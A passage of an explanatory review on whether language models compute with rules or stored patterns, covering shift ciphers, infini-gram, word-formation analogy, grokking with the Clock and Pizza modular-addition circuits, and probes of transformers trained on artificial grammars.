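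These scores could come from a separate store of examples for each shift or from a single procedure that often makes mistakes. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, looked for signs of both by having GPT-4 decode seven-letter words one letter at a time. It averaged 32 per cent over the 25 shifts. A model that counts through the alphabet and sometimes miscounts should do worse the further it has to count. GPT-4's accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, but rose again between 20 and 25, as though it was counting the shorter way round the alphabet. Decoding a shift of 25, for example, takes only one step forwards.

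There were signs of memorisation as well. Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, even though that shift takes the most counting when one can count in either direction. Accuracy also ranged from 26 per cent for improbable strings of letters to 70 per cent for common words. Yet GPT-4 got almost all of the same problems right when they used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic but didn't apply it reliably to the alphabet. A low score on the rare version of a task is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the rule.

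Models trained to reason at length before answering show smaller gaps. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o1 decoded shift ciphers of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answers were probable sentences, but did better on 13 when they were less probable. Its accuracy on the cipher task ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. It also used far more tokens on the shift of 12, the rarer one, even where its accuracy was nearly the same, so two tasks can differ in difficulty for the model even when its scores on them are equal.

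A later model almost closed the gap on high-probability words. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested 25 such words at each of the 25 shifts, asking for step-by-step solutions. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, decoded 98.4 per cent of the words (615 of 625), compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4o and 44.2 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B. The test doesn't measure how well o3-mini handles improbable answers, but it does show that a model can handle rare shifts reliably when it writes out the steps. Each step then involves only one letter, which the model could still look up.

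### Lookup tables built from a corpus

Another approach is to build a lookup table from a corpus and compare its predictions with a model's. An n-gram table predicts a token by counting which tokens followed the previous n − 1 tokens in the corpus. Short contexts leave out useful information, but long ones often have no match, so backoff shortens the context until there is a match.

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a version with no upper limit on the length of the context. It works as follows:

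1. Search the corpus for the whole text so far.
2. If there is no match, drop the first token and search again, until what remains occurs at least once.
3. Count the tokens that follow the matching passages, and divide each count by the total to get a probability.

Suppose the longest match for a story in progress is "sat down at the piano and", which occurs 40 times in the corpus. If "played" comes next in 22 of those passages and "began" in 10, their probabilities are 0.55 and 0.25.

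Listing the counts for contexts of every length would take far too much space. Infini-gram instead stores the corpus together with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. Passages with the same opening words are next to each other, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. The corpus and the array together take seven bytes per token.

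Using a corpus of 360 billion tokens, infini-gram correctly predicted 47 per cent of the tokens in human-written documents from outside the corpus. A table limited to five-token sequences correctly predicted 29 per cent. When infini-gram could match 15 or more preceding tokens, it was right more than 75 per cent of the time. These figures measure agreement with human writing, so they don't show what share of a language model's predictions come from lookup. Infini-gram's predictions matched text generated by language models about as often as they matched human text.

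GPT-J, one of the models in the study, was trained on the same corpus, a public collection called the Pile. Combining its predictions with infini-gram's reduced its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 6.51 to 5.85. Infini-gram's index therefore contained useful information that GPT-J lacked. This is unsurprising because the index takes about 2.5 terabytes, while GPT-J's weights take about 13 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

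Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, compared tables directly with the predictions of a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Nguyen's 378 rules use up to seven preceding tokens, and can require an exact match for a token, leave it out, or accept any token in its place. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what follows those exact words in the corpus, another counts what follows "the dog", and another counts what follows "the", any word, and then "dog".

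An ordinary backoff rule gave the same top prediction as the transformer for 56.7 per cent of tokens. Nguyen then chose, for each token separately, the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. This raised agreement to 78 per cent, or 79 per cent with a different measure of closeness. The equivalent figure for a larger transformer trained on Wikipedia was 68 per cent.

The higher figures depend on choosing the rule after seeing the transformer's output. With 378 rules to choose from, some will agree by chance, and the method doesn't predict which rule will fit the next token. Nguyen therefore calls the result a description of the transformer's predictions, not an explanation. Selecting the right rule for each context might be as complex as making the prediction directly, and could itself rely on either a compact procedure or many stored patterns.

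Nguyen also tracked the transformer's predictions during training. They first moved closer to rules that use up to four tokens and later away from them, while continuing to approach rules that use six or seven. Simple tables therefore describe the model better early in training than at the end.

Lookup tables handle long contexts poorly because few long contexts recur. The version of TinyStories used in *What's in a Tree* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) has 529 million tokens and a vocabulary of 8,192, which allows about 2.5 × 10²⁷ possible seven-token sequences. The paper introduces "tree-grams", which, like n-gram tables, use a limited number of preceding tokens, but are trained networks that store no counts. A tree-gram merges the vectors of neighbouring tokens, then merges the results, and so on, for five rounds when n = 32. It can respond to a context that never occurred in training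 as long as it has learned to merge the parts.

Up to about n = 8, tree-grams predicted the next token about as well as is possible from so little context, according to the best available estimate, while count tables did much worse. Combining reusable parts therefore predicts text better than storing whole contexts, even over a few words. With longer contexts, tree-grams fell behind deep transformers with the same number of parameters, although Das and colleagues think better training might account for some of the gap. However, a transformer might make equally good predictions in a different way, and learned merges could themselves encode many small heuristics.

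### Rules and analogies in word formation

Tests of regular grammar can't distinguish rules from analogies, because both give the same answers. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies a part of English where usage varies, the choice of -ity or -ness to turn an adjective into a noun. Adjectives ending in -able usually take -ity, as in "availability", and those ending in -ish take -ness, as in "selfishness". Adjectives ending in -ive and -ous are less predictable, as "sensitive" becomes "sensitivity" but "attentive" becomes "attentiveness".

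The researchers chose GPT-J because its training text, the Pile, is public. They fitted two existing models of human word formation to the adjectives and nouns in the Pile and checked which better predicted GPT-J's choices for invented words.

The rule-based model, the Minimal Generalization Learner, starts from individual pairs such as "sensitive" and "sensitivity". It merges pairs that share sounds into increasingly general rules, such as "after -tive, use -ity". It scores each rule by how often the rule holds in the vocabulary, and can adjust the score for the number of words that support the rule. A new adjective takes the ending given by the highest-scoring rule that applies to it.

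The analogical model, called the Generalized Context Model, stores all the pairs and forms no rules. For a new adjective x, it adds up the similarity between x and every stored adjective wⱼ that takes -ness:

S(-ness) = Σⱼ fⱼ × sim(x, wⱼ)

It does the same for -ity and chooses the ending with the higher total. In the type-based version, fⱼ is 1 for every word. In the token-based version, fⱼ is the number of times the word occurs, so common words have more influence. The rule-based model was also fitted both ways.

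They then generated 50 adjectives for each of the four endings, such as "friquish" and "cormasive". Neither the adjectives nor the nouns formed from them occur in the Pile. The team compared the probabilities that GPT-J gave to the two possible nouns, using 12 different prompts. The table gives the share of GPT-J's choices that each model predicted:

| Ending | Nouns in the Pile (-ity / -ness) | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
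|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 11,081 / 1,034 | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 0 / 1,502 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 4,508 / 2,438 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 1,372 / 2,450 | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

For the regular endings, all four versions made identical predictions. For the variable ones, the token-based analogical model came closest to GPT-J. For the invented word "pepulative", for example, the rule-based model predicted -ity because words ending in -tive usually take it. The token-based analogical model predicted -ness, largely because of similar words such as "manipulative", which occurs 1,544 times in the Pile with -ness and only 26 times with -ity. GPT-J also predicted -ness.

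The analogical model beats the better rule-based version by only about two words out of 50 for -ous and about one word for -ive, and the -ive difference isn't statistically significant. Even the best model fails to predict about three in ten of GPT-J's choices for these endings. The comparison therefore favours analogy over one particular rule-learning system, but it doesn't show that analogy accounts for everything GPT-J does.

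Hofmann and colleagues also considered a mixed account, in which GPT-J uses rules for regular endings and analogy for the rest. A rule builds each noun afresh, they argue, so it shouldn't matter how often a noun appeared in training. They took adjectives for which the Pile contains only the -ity noun or only the -ness noun, and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that noun to the missing alternative. In all ten adjective classes they examined, including the most regular, the preference was stronger for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for nouns that occurred ten times or fewer. The effect was larger in classes where -ity and -ness compete more. GPT-J even preferred "turgeishity" and "prienishity" with one prompt, although the training data contained no nouns in -ishity.

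They conclude that GPT-J stores large numbers of these nouns and that it handles none of the ten classes by rule. The evidence for storage is strong, but the second conclusion doesn't follow from it. A rule could raise the logit of -ness after every adjective in -ish, and a memory of a particular noun could raise it further. The preference would then be stronger for common nouns even though the rule applied in every case. The frequency effect therefore excludes a rule that works alone, but not a rule combined with memory. Invented adjectives have no such memories, but the two models make the same predictions for those in regular classes. German articles, whose forms depend on gender and case, raise the same problem, and researchers have used models' internals to study it.

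GPT-J's choices also differed from people's. When 22 native English speakers chose between the nouns, the type-based analogical model best predicted the majority preference, matching it for 76 per cent of -ive words and 64 per cent of -ous words. GPT-J matched it for 63 and 50 per cent, and GPT-4 for 44 and 40 per cent. People seem to count each word once, however often they meet it, while the language models give more weight to common words.

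A test of rare existing words gave a similar result. People tend to find a rare word such as "precancellation" familiar because they recognise its parts. GPT-J gave rare words with recognisable parts slightly lower probabilities than rare words without them. This suggests that it uses word structure less than people do, although the words with recognisable parts were also a little less frequent in the Pile.

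### What a new proof excludes

Mathematics provides further evidence against stored answers. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which The New York Times covered in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reported that the refutation came with a proof checked in the proof language Lean. The hypothesis held that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions that each involve at most three variables. Many other results assumed the hypothesis, and nobody had published a refutation for the AI to retrieve. Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*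 (October 2026), and an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

OpenAI's proof as a whole was new, but its individual steps may not have been. Mathematicians reuse small moves, such as expanding a definition, applying a known lemma or splitting a problem into cases. If a model had learned 10,000 such moves, it could arrange them into 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 moves. Almost all of these would be new, and very few would prove anything. Finding a proof among them requires a good way to choose the next move, or to recognise and abandon bad attempts.

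That ability could come from a compact method of reasoning, or from a very large number of heuristics about which moves tend to help in which situations, with the model using its written working to keep track of intermediate results. The finished proof is equally correct either way. The Lean check establishes that each step follows from earlier ones, but doesn't show how the model chose it.

### Different mechanisms, identical outputs

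Even perfect performance on every possible input can leave the mechanism open. Suppose that a model decodes every shift cipher correctly, at every shift and for messages of any length. It might number the letters from 0 to 25 and decode the letter at position p with a shift of k by computing

(p − k) mod 26

where "mod 26" means wrapping round at the end of the alphabet. Alternatively, it might store the answer for each of the 26 letters at each of the 25 shifts, which takes only 650 entries. The two methods give the same output for every message, so no test of outputs can separate them. Longer messages would expose a table of whole messages, just as longer conversations would expose Block's machine, but they don't expose a table of letters.

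If the alphabet grew to 100 letters, the table would need 9,900 entries, while the formula would only need 26 replaced with 100. A trained model, however, has learned a particular alphabet. A tester could describe a larger alphabet in the prompt, but that would test the model's ability to follow new instructions rather than the method it uses for ordinary letters.

Errors are more informative than correct answers, as GPT-4's jump in accuracy on ciphers with a shift of 13 illustrates. But random slips in a general procedure can produce the same error rates as gaps in a store of patterns, so errors don't settle whether a model uses rules or lookups. A model may also contain two mechanisms for the same task, like the two sets of copying heads that Feucht and colleagues separated by ablation. The outputs of the intact models did not reveal the second mechanism.

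Decoding a shift cipher is a form of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. A small network can learn this from examples alone. Whether it stores the answers or computes them depends on how it represents the numbers internally and what its layers do with them.

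## Small transformers trained on modular addition

A small transformer could solve modular addition with either a lookup table or a rule. The answer to a + b modulo 113 is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Each input runs from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 cases. Storing each answer takes about 6.8 bits, or about 87,000 bits for the full table. The one-layer transformer described below has about 227,000 weights, so at two bits per weight it could store about five copies of the table.

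Researchers train the network on some of the cases and test it on the rest. Correct answers on the unseen cases could come from a rule, analogy or many partial patterns. The network is small enough that researchers can find out which by examining its weights.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on tables of this kind. Each number was a separate arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about a number only from the equations that contained it. In one run, on division modulo 97, the network was trained on half of the equations. It got nearly all of them right within 1,000 training steps, but stayed close to chance on the other half for about 100,000 steps. After nearly a million steps, it got almost all of those right too. The team called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

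The delay was longer when networks trained on less data. For one operation, when the network saw 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing a further 1 per cent of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. On some operations, networks did not generalise at all. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks that saw as much as 95 per cent of the table only memorised it within the training time allowed.

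### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes after grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the pairs modulo 113, or about 3,830. It fitted those pairs within about 1,400 passes through the training data and became correct on the others after about 10,000.

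The algorithm they found treats numbers as angles, like hours on a clock face with 113 marks. A frequency k sets how far round the circle each step goes: the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. For each frequency, the network does the following:

1. The starting vectors of the two numbers supply cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and MLP neurons multiply these and combine the products, which gives the angle of the sum:

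   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)  
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output weights compare that angle with the angle of every candidate answer c:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The last expression reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which is exactly when c is the right answer. The network doesn't need to divide by 113, because a full turn around the circle returns to the same point.

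For a = 100, b = 20 and k = 14, the angles are 140.2° and 172.0°, leaving out whole turns. Their cosines are −0.768 and −0.990, and their sines are 0.640 and 0.139. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.672 and a sine of −0.741 for the sum of the angles, so the sum is 312.2°. The candidate c = 7 has the same angle, so its score is 0.672² + 0.741² = 1.

With this frequency alone, the answer 15 does almost as well. It is eight places away from 7, and eight steps at k = 14 come to 112/113 of a turn, so its score is 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies. With equal weights, the sums are:

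| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 15 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The right answer scores 2.41 higher than the wrong answer 23, and no other wrong answer scores higher than 23 does. To get the same lead from k = 14 alone, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 1,560, which would take much larger weights.

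This procedure still uses tables. The network stores a starting vector for each of the 113 numbers, and each vector has to supply ten values, a sine and a cosine at each of five frequencies. That makes 1,130 values, and the output weights need another 1,130. These tables have an entry for each number rather than for each pair of numbers, as the full addition table does.

### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

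Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the weights with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of values into waves of different frequencies. With 113 numbers, 56 frequencies are possible. Only six had appreciable strength in the starting vectors, and the later parts of the network used the five in the table above. The weights that lead from the MLP neurons to the logits can be described almost entirely by ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55 per cent of the size of the weights.

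The activations also fit the formulas. Along each of the ten directions, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) accounts for 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the neurons' combined output. A sum of five cosine waves, with one fitted coefficient each, accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's 113³ (about 1.4 million) logits over all inputs and candidate answers.

The team also removed these waves to test whether the network relies on them, which a good fit alone doesn't prove. Taking any of the five frequencies out of the logits greatly increased the loss, which measures how little probability the network gives to right answers. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent. When the team removed the ten directions from the MLP's output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving every answer the same probability. Four more networks,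 trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed.

### How the rule replaces the table

The same ablations can track how the algorithm develops during training. "Restricted loss" is the loss when only the final network's five frequencies are kept in the logits, so it falls as the rule forms. "Excluded loss" is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. It stays low as long as memorised answers are available, because they are spread over many frequencies.

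| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The rule therefore forms gradually, over thousands of epochs in which accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changes. Meanwhile, the network contains both mechanisms, and the memorised component causes errors on unseen pairs. Accuracy jumps when training removes this component. The two measures depend on the final frequencies, so the researchers could calculate them only after training, and the measures don't predict when accuracy will jump.

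Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why the rule replaces the table even though the network learns the table first. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which favours efficient circuits, meaning those that produce large logits from small weights. A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store more examples, while the rule's efficiency stays the same. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient.

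Varma and colleagues confirmed four new predictions of this account. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule returns to low accuracy on unseen cases after further training on too little data. Training can therefore replace a rule with a table, as well as the reverse. Another prediction was "semi-grokking", in which delayed generalisation reaches only partial accuracy.

Weight decay differs from a penalty on description length, since a small weight can take as many bits to write down as a large one. On this task, though, weight decay also seems to favor shorter descriptions. Beckmann and Queloz cite work by DeMoss and colleagues (2024) in which measures of a network's complexity fell as it grokked.

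Weight decay is not strictly necessary either. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without it or some other form of regularisation, but the run on division modulo 97 grokked with none. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) traced many such failures to rounding errors in the step that turns logits into probabilities. When they prevented these errors, networks grokked without regularisation.

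When training does use weight decay, its strength affects whether the network groks. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports on 1,890 transformers trained on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of learning rate and weight decay. Over a wide range, the learning rate at which networks began to grok was inversely proportional to the weight decay. On one side of that boundary, the networks kept their memorised answers, although the task and architecture were the same.

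### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that small changes to the architecture can produce a different rule. Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, which they called the Clock, has to multiply values that come from a by values that come from b. Attention can do this because it multiplies each value by a weight that depends on the input. When Zhong and colleagues held the attention weights constant and trained the network on addition modulo 59, it still got every answer right.

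With fixed attention, the network can only average the two points on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 2 + 3, 12 + 5 and 9 + 8 all come to 5 o'clock. The midpoints of these pairs lie on a single line through the centre, running from half past two to half past eight. Each possible sum has its own line, and the network identifies the sum by finding the line nearest to the midpoint. The region around each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza, hence the name. In symbols, the midpoint is

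cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

and the score for a candidate c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor is a weakness specific to the Pizza, because it shrinks to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different sums, but the midpoint of each pair is at the centre. Other frequencies compensate by placing the same numbers at different distances from each other.

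Zhong and colleagues tested for the Pizza formula's weakness by keeping only one circle of a trained network's starting vectors. Accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall and to zero for particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4 per cent. For each single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. The team then varied how much attention could depend on the input. Networks with nearly fixed attention tended to use the Pizza method, while those with ordinary attention tended to use the Clock. Wider networks switched to the Clock only when attention could depend more on the input.

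Showing that a network uses a compact rule therefore doesn't establish which rule it uses. The explanation also had a large gap, because only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had clearly circular starting vectors. In others, the vectors formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

The distinction between the two algorithms is disputed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared the inputs to groups of neurons that share a frequency across hundreds of networks. If attention had already computed the angle of the sum, as the Clock requires, these inputs would form a circle. They formed a filled disc, as the Pizza requires, in networks of both kinds, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues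 conclude that the Clock doesn't arise naturally in practice. This challenges the account of how the network combines the two angles, but not the evidence that it uses a few frequencies and adds up cosine scores.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes both procedures as versions of one strategy, related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, the remainders of a number from 0 to 90 after division by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify it. If they are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each frequency in a network similarly narrows the answer, though less exactly, to a group of candidates that lie close together on that frequency's circle. In the worked example, k = 14 leaves both 7 and 15 as candidates, and k = 35 rules out 15.

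This account also predicts how the mechanism grows with the modulus n. McCracken and colleagues proved that, if each neuron computes a wave of a single frequency, a number of frequencies proportional to log n is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others. Across networks they trained with different values of n, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve. Going from n = 100 to n = 10,000 should roughly double the number of frequencies, while the full addition table grows from 10,000 entries to 100 million.

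### The MLP as numerical integration

These explanations still treated the MLP as a table of inputs and outputs. Zhong and colleagues had shown that it turns the midpoint into the angle of the sum, but only by running it on every possible input and checking the results. Nanda and colleagues had described the MLP's inputs and outputs without explaining how its neurons produce the result. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) derived a formula for this step in Pizza networks with 512 neurons, again modulo 59.

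Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has its own phase φ, an angle that shifts its wave. It computes a cosine and passes it through the function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The neuron's effect on the logits is another wave, whose phase is almost exactly 2φ. Leaving aside the factor that depends on a − b, neurons at a given frequency would, if there were infinitely many with evenly spread phases, compute the integral

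∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score the network needs. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral in the way that a student estimates the area under a curve, by adding up rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle. Its phase determines where the height is measured, and its weights determine the width.

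In the main network, this approximation differed from the exact integral by 3 to 5 per cent, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the error using only the weights, rather than running the MLP on every input. Computing this limit takes time proportional to the number of weights. The length of such a proof can measure how compact an explanation is. The proved limits were 48 to 70 per cent, far above the actual error but low enough to show that the formula isn't worthless. Yip and colleagues say they don't fully understand how the rectangles' errors cancel.

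The Pizza formula also left out most neurons' weak response to twice their main frequency. This response adds most to the right answer's score when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza is weakest. As a result, the Clock formula accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in this network's logits, compared with 86 per cent for the Pizza formula. Among 151 networks trained from different starting points, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. In those 100, the integral was accurate to within 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the frequencies.

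Each of these neurons has a pattern to match and a fixed vector to add, which makes the MLP look like a lookup table. But the 512 pairs of patterns and vectors sample a few smooth curves at different points rather than storing 512 separate facts, and a short formula describes nearly all the pairs.

### Signs of grokking in pretraining

These experiments show that gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, can replace memorised answers with a compact rule, though under unusual conditions. The network learns one task with an exact solution, and it trains on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, usually with strong weight decay. A language model learns many tasks at once from varied text, and it trains on most of that text only about once.

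Grokking is weaker or absent in some other settings. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it on images of digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was less dramatic and needed a non-standard training set-up. *Too Big to Think* (2025) trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters on addition and subtraction for 1.5 million steps. The model reached about 98 per cent accuracy on the kinds of problem it was trained on, but it never solved any of the 40 held-out problems that combined 5 and 7.

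A model may have learned a rule even if it generalises without a delay. When Nanda and colleagues trained their networks on enough of the addition table, errors on seen and unseen pairs fell together, without grokking. Language models constantly receive new text, so they could form rules without first memorising the examples. Morris and colleagues' models began to generalise once the data exceeded their storage capacity, which suggests that limited capacity could also move a model from lookup to generalisation, without repeating the same examples.

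In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) made the main attempt to find grokking in the pretraining of a large model. They studied ten saved versions of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model trained in nearly a single pass through its data. They counted a passage as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each version to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge. Test scores often rose well after the loss on related training passages had settled. The delay differed between groups of data and was longer for passages the model learned later.

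Li and colleagues also recorded the pathway each passage takes through OLMoE, which sends a token through only some of the subnetworks, called experts, in each layer. After the loss had settled, the pathways of different passages became more alike, and the choice of experts became more consistent from one layer to the next. The researchers interpret this as a shift from memorising individual passages to using knowledge that many passages share.

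This is weaker evidence than the modular addition work that a rule replaced a lookup table. A model can have a low loss on a passage because the passage is easy to predict from others, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies might have called this generalisation. Test scores might also lag only because the tests require different skills from predicting the training text. The analysis of delays focused on test questions that the model eventually answered correctly and consistently, which made it more likely to find a late improvement. The pathways do show that the model kept reorganising its computation after the loss settled. But the experts that passages share could hold a common set of heuristics rather than a rule, and nobody extracted an algorithm from the experts or removed one to see what failed.

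Later work has explained the small networks in more detail. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how frequencies compete within each neuron early in training. Which frequency wins depends on the random starting weights, and weight decay later removes what is left of the others. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) cites studies in which networks trained on some wrong answers learned the rule while a separate subnetwork memorised the errors. No one has yet followed a rule in a large model from its formation to the removal of the memorised answers it replaces. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have most completely tracked how a mechanism forms.

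## Small transformers trained on artificial grammars and on Othello

Language has a more complex structure than modular addition, which is a single operation on two numbers. Phrases nest inside other phrases, and the next word can depend on a choice made hundreds of words earlier. To study this kind of structure, researchers have trained small transformers on artificial languages and on records of board games. Both allow far too many sequences to memorise, and each sequence follows exact rules that the researchers know but never show to the network.

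### A grammar with seven levels

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote context-free grammars with seven levels. The top level has one starting symbol, the next five have three hidden symbols each, and the bottom level has the visible symbols 1, 2 and 3. Every rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the level below, so a string has at most 3⁶ = 729 symbols. In the hardest grammar, each hidden symbol has three or four rules, the median string has 247 symbols, and there are probably more than 10⁸⁰ strings.

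The grammar is small, with at most 64 rules of at most four symbols each, or about 1,300 bits at five bits per symbol. But its strings are hard to parse because a short run of visible symbols can come from several different hidden ones. English is easier to parse. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters could learn a grammar taken from the Penn Treebank, but only networks about as large as GPT-2 small, with 86 million parameters, could learn the hardest artificial grammar.

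Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks of that size to predict the next symbol, each on 4.9 billion newly generated symbols, or roughly 20 million strings. They then gave each network either nothing or the first 50 symbols of a new string, had it generate the rest, and checked the result against the grammar. Most completions broke no rules. The networks also came close to the grammar's probabilities. Strings from the hardest grammar carry about 268 bits of information each, and those from the best network carried 270.

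A network could write grammatical strings by repeating a small stock of memorised ones. Allen-Zhu and Li tested for this using the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because the group forms 253 pairs. In the same way, 20,000 samples form 200 million pairs, so if a network could produce only 20 million equally likely outputs, about ten pairs would match.

The researchers compared the visible strings and also the sequences of hidden symbols at the fifth level, since a network might store a few outlines and vary only the details. They found no repeats, which implied at least about 4 × 10⁸ different sequences at that level, more than the network has parameters. This rules out a small store of whole strings or outlines, but the network could still store partial patterns.

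### Hidden symbols in the activations

To find out whether the networks represent the grammar's structure, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations. Here, the probes were linear, so they could only take weighted sums of the activations, and they had to identify the hidden symbol above each visible one at every level. The table gives their accuracy on the hardest grammar, as a percentage:

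| Level of the hidden symbol | Untrained network | Standard GPT-2 design | Relative positions | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (just above the visible symbols) | 71.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 49.9 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 98.2 |
| 4 | 44.6 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| 3 | 59.1 | 88.4 | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| 2 (just below the starting symbol) | 68.6 | 85.9 | 93.5 | 93.5 |

The standard design labels each position by its place in the text. The "relative positions" network instead uses the distance between positions, and the "fixed attention" network takes plain averages over preceding stretches of text, regardless of their content. All three did far better than the untrained network, although none was given the hidden symbols during training.

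The probes could identify a phrase's hidden symbol from just the activations at the phrase's last position and the positions immediately next to it. They could read symbols near the visible level of the grammar from early layers, but symbols nearer the top only from later layers.

In another experiment, each visible symbol stood for a group of words, as "noun" stands for many nouns. The networks gave words from the same group similar starting vectors. This part of the mechanism is a lookup table with one entry per token, as in modular addition.

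### Parsing a short string

The standard way to parse such languages is dynamic programming, which solves short stretches of a string, stores the answers and combines them into answers for longer stretches. A small grammar of the same kind illustrates it:

R → P Q  
P → 1 2 or 1 2 1  
Q → 1 3 or 2 3

Suppose the string is 1 2 1 3. A parser that reads from left to right and takes the longest possible P would choose 1 2 1. That leaves only 3, which isn't a Q, so the parser would wrongly reject the string. Dynamic programming considers both possibilities. Let DP(i, j, a) be true if symbols i+1 through j can come from the hidden symbol a.

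| Stretch | Symbols | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Positions 1 to 2 | 1 2 | DP(0, 2, P) is true |
| Positions 1 to 3 | 1 2 1 | DP(0, 3, P) is true |
| Positions 3 to 4 | 1 3 | DP(2, 4, Q) is true |
| Position 4 | 3 | DP(3, 4, Q) is false |
| Positions 1 to 4 | 1 2 1 3 | DP(0, 4, R) is true |

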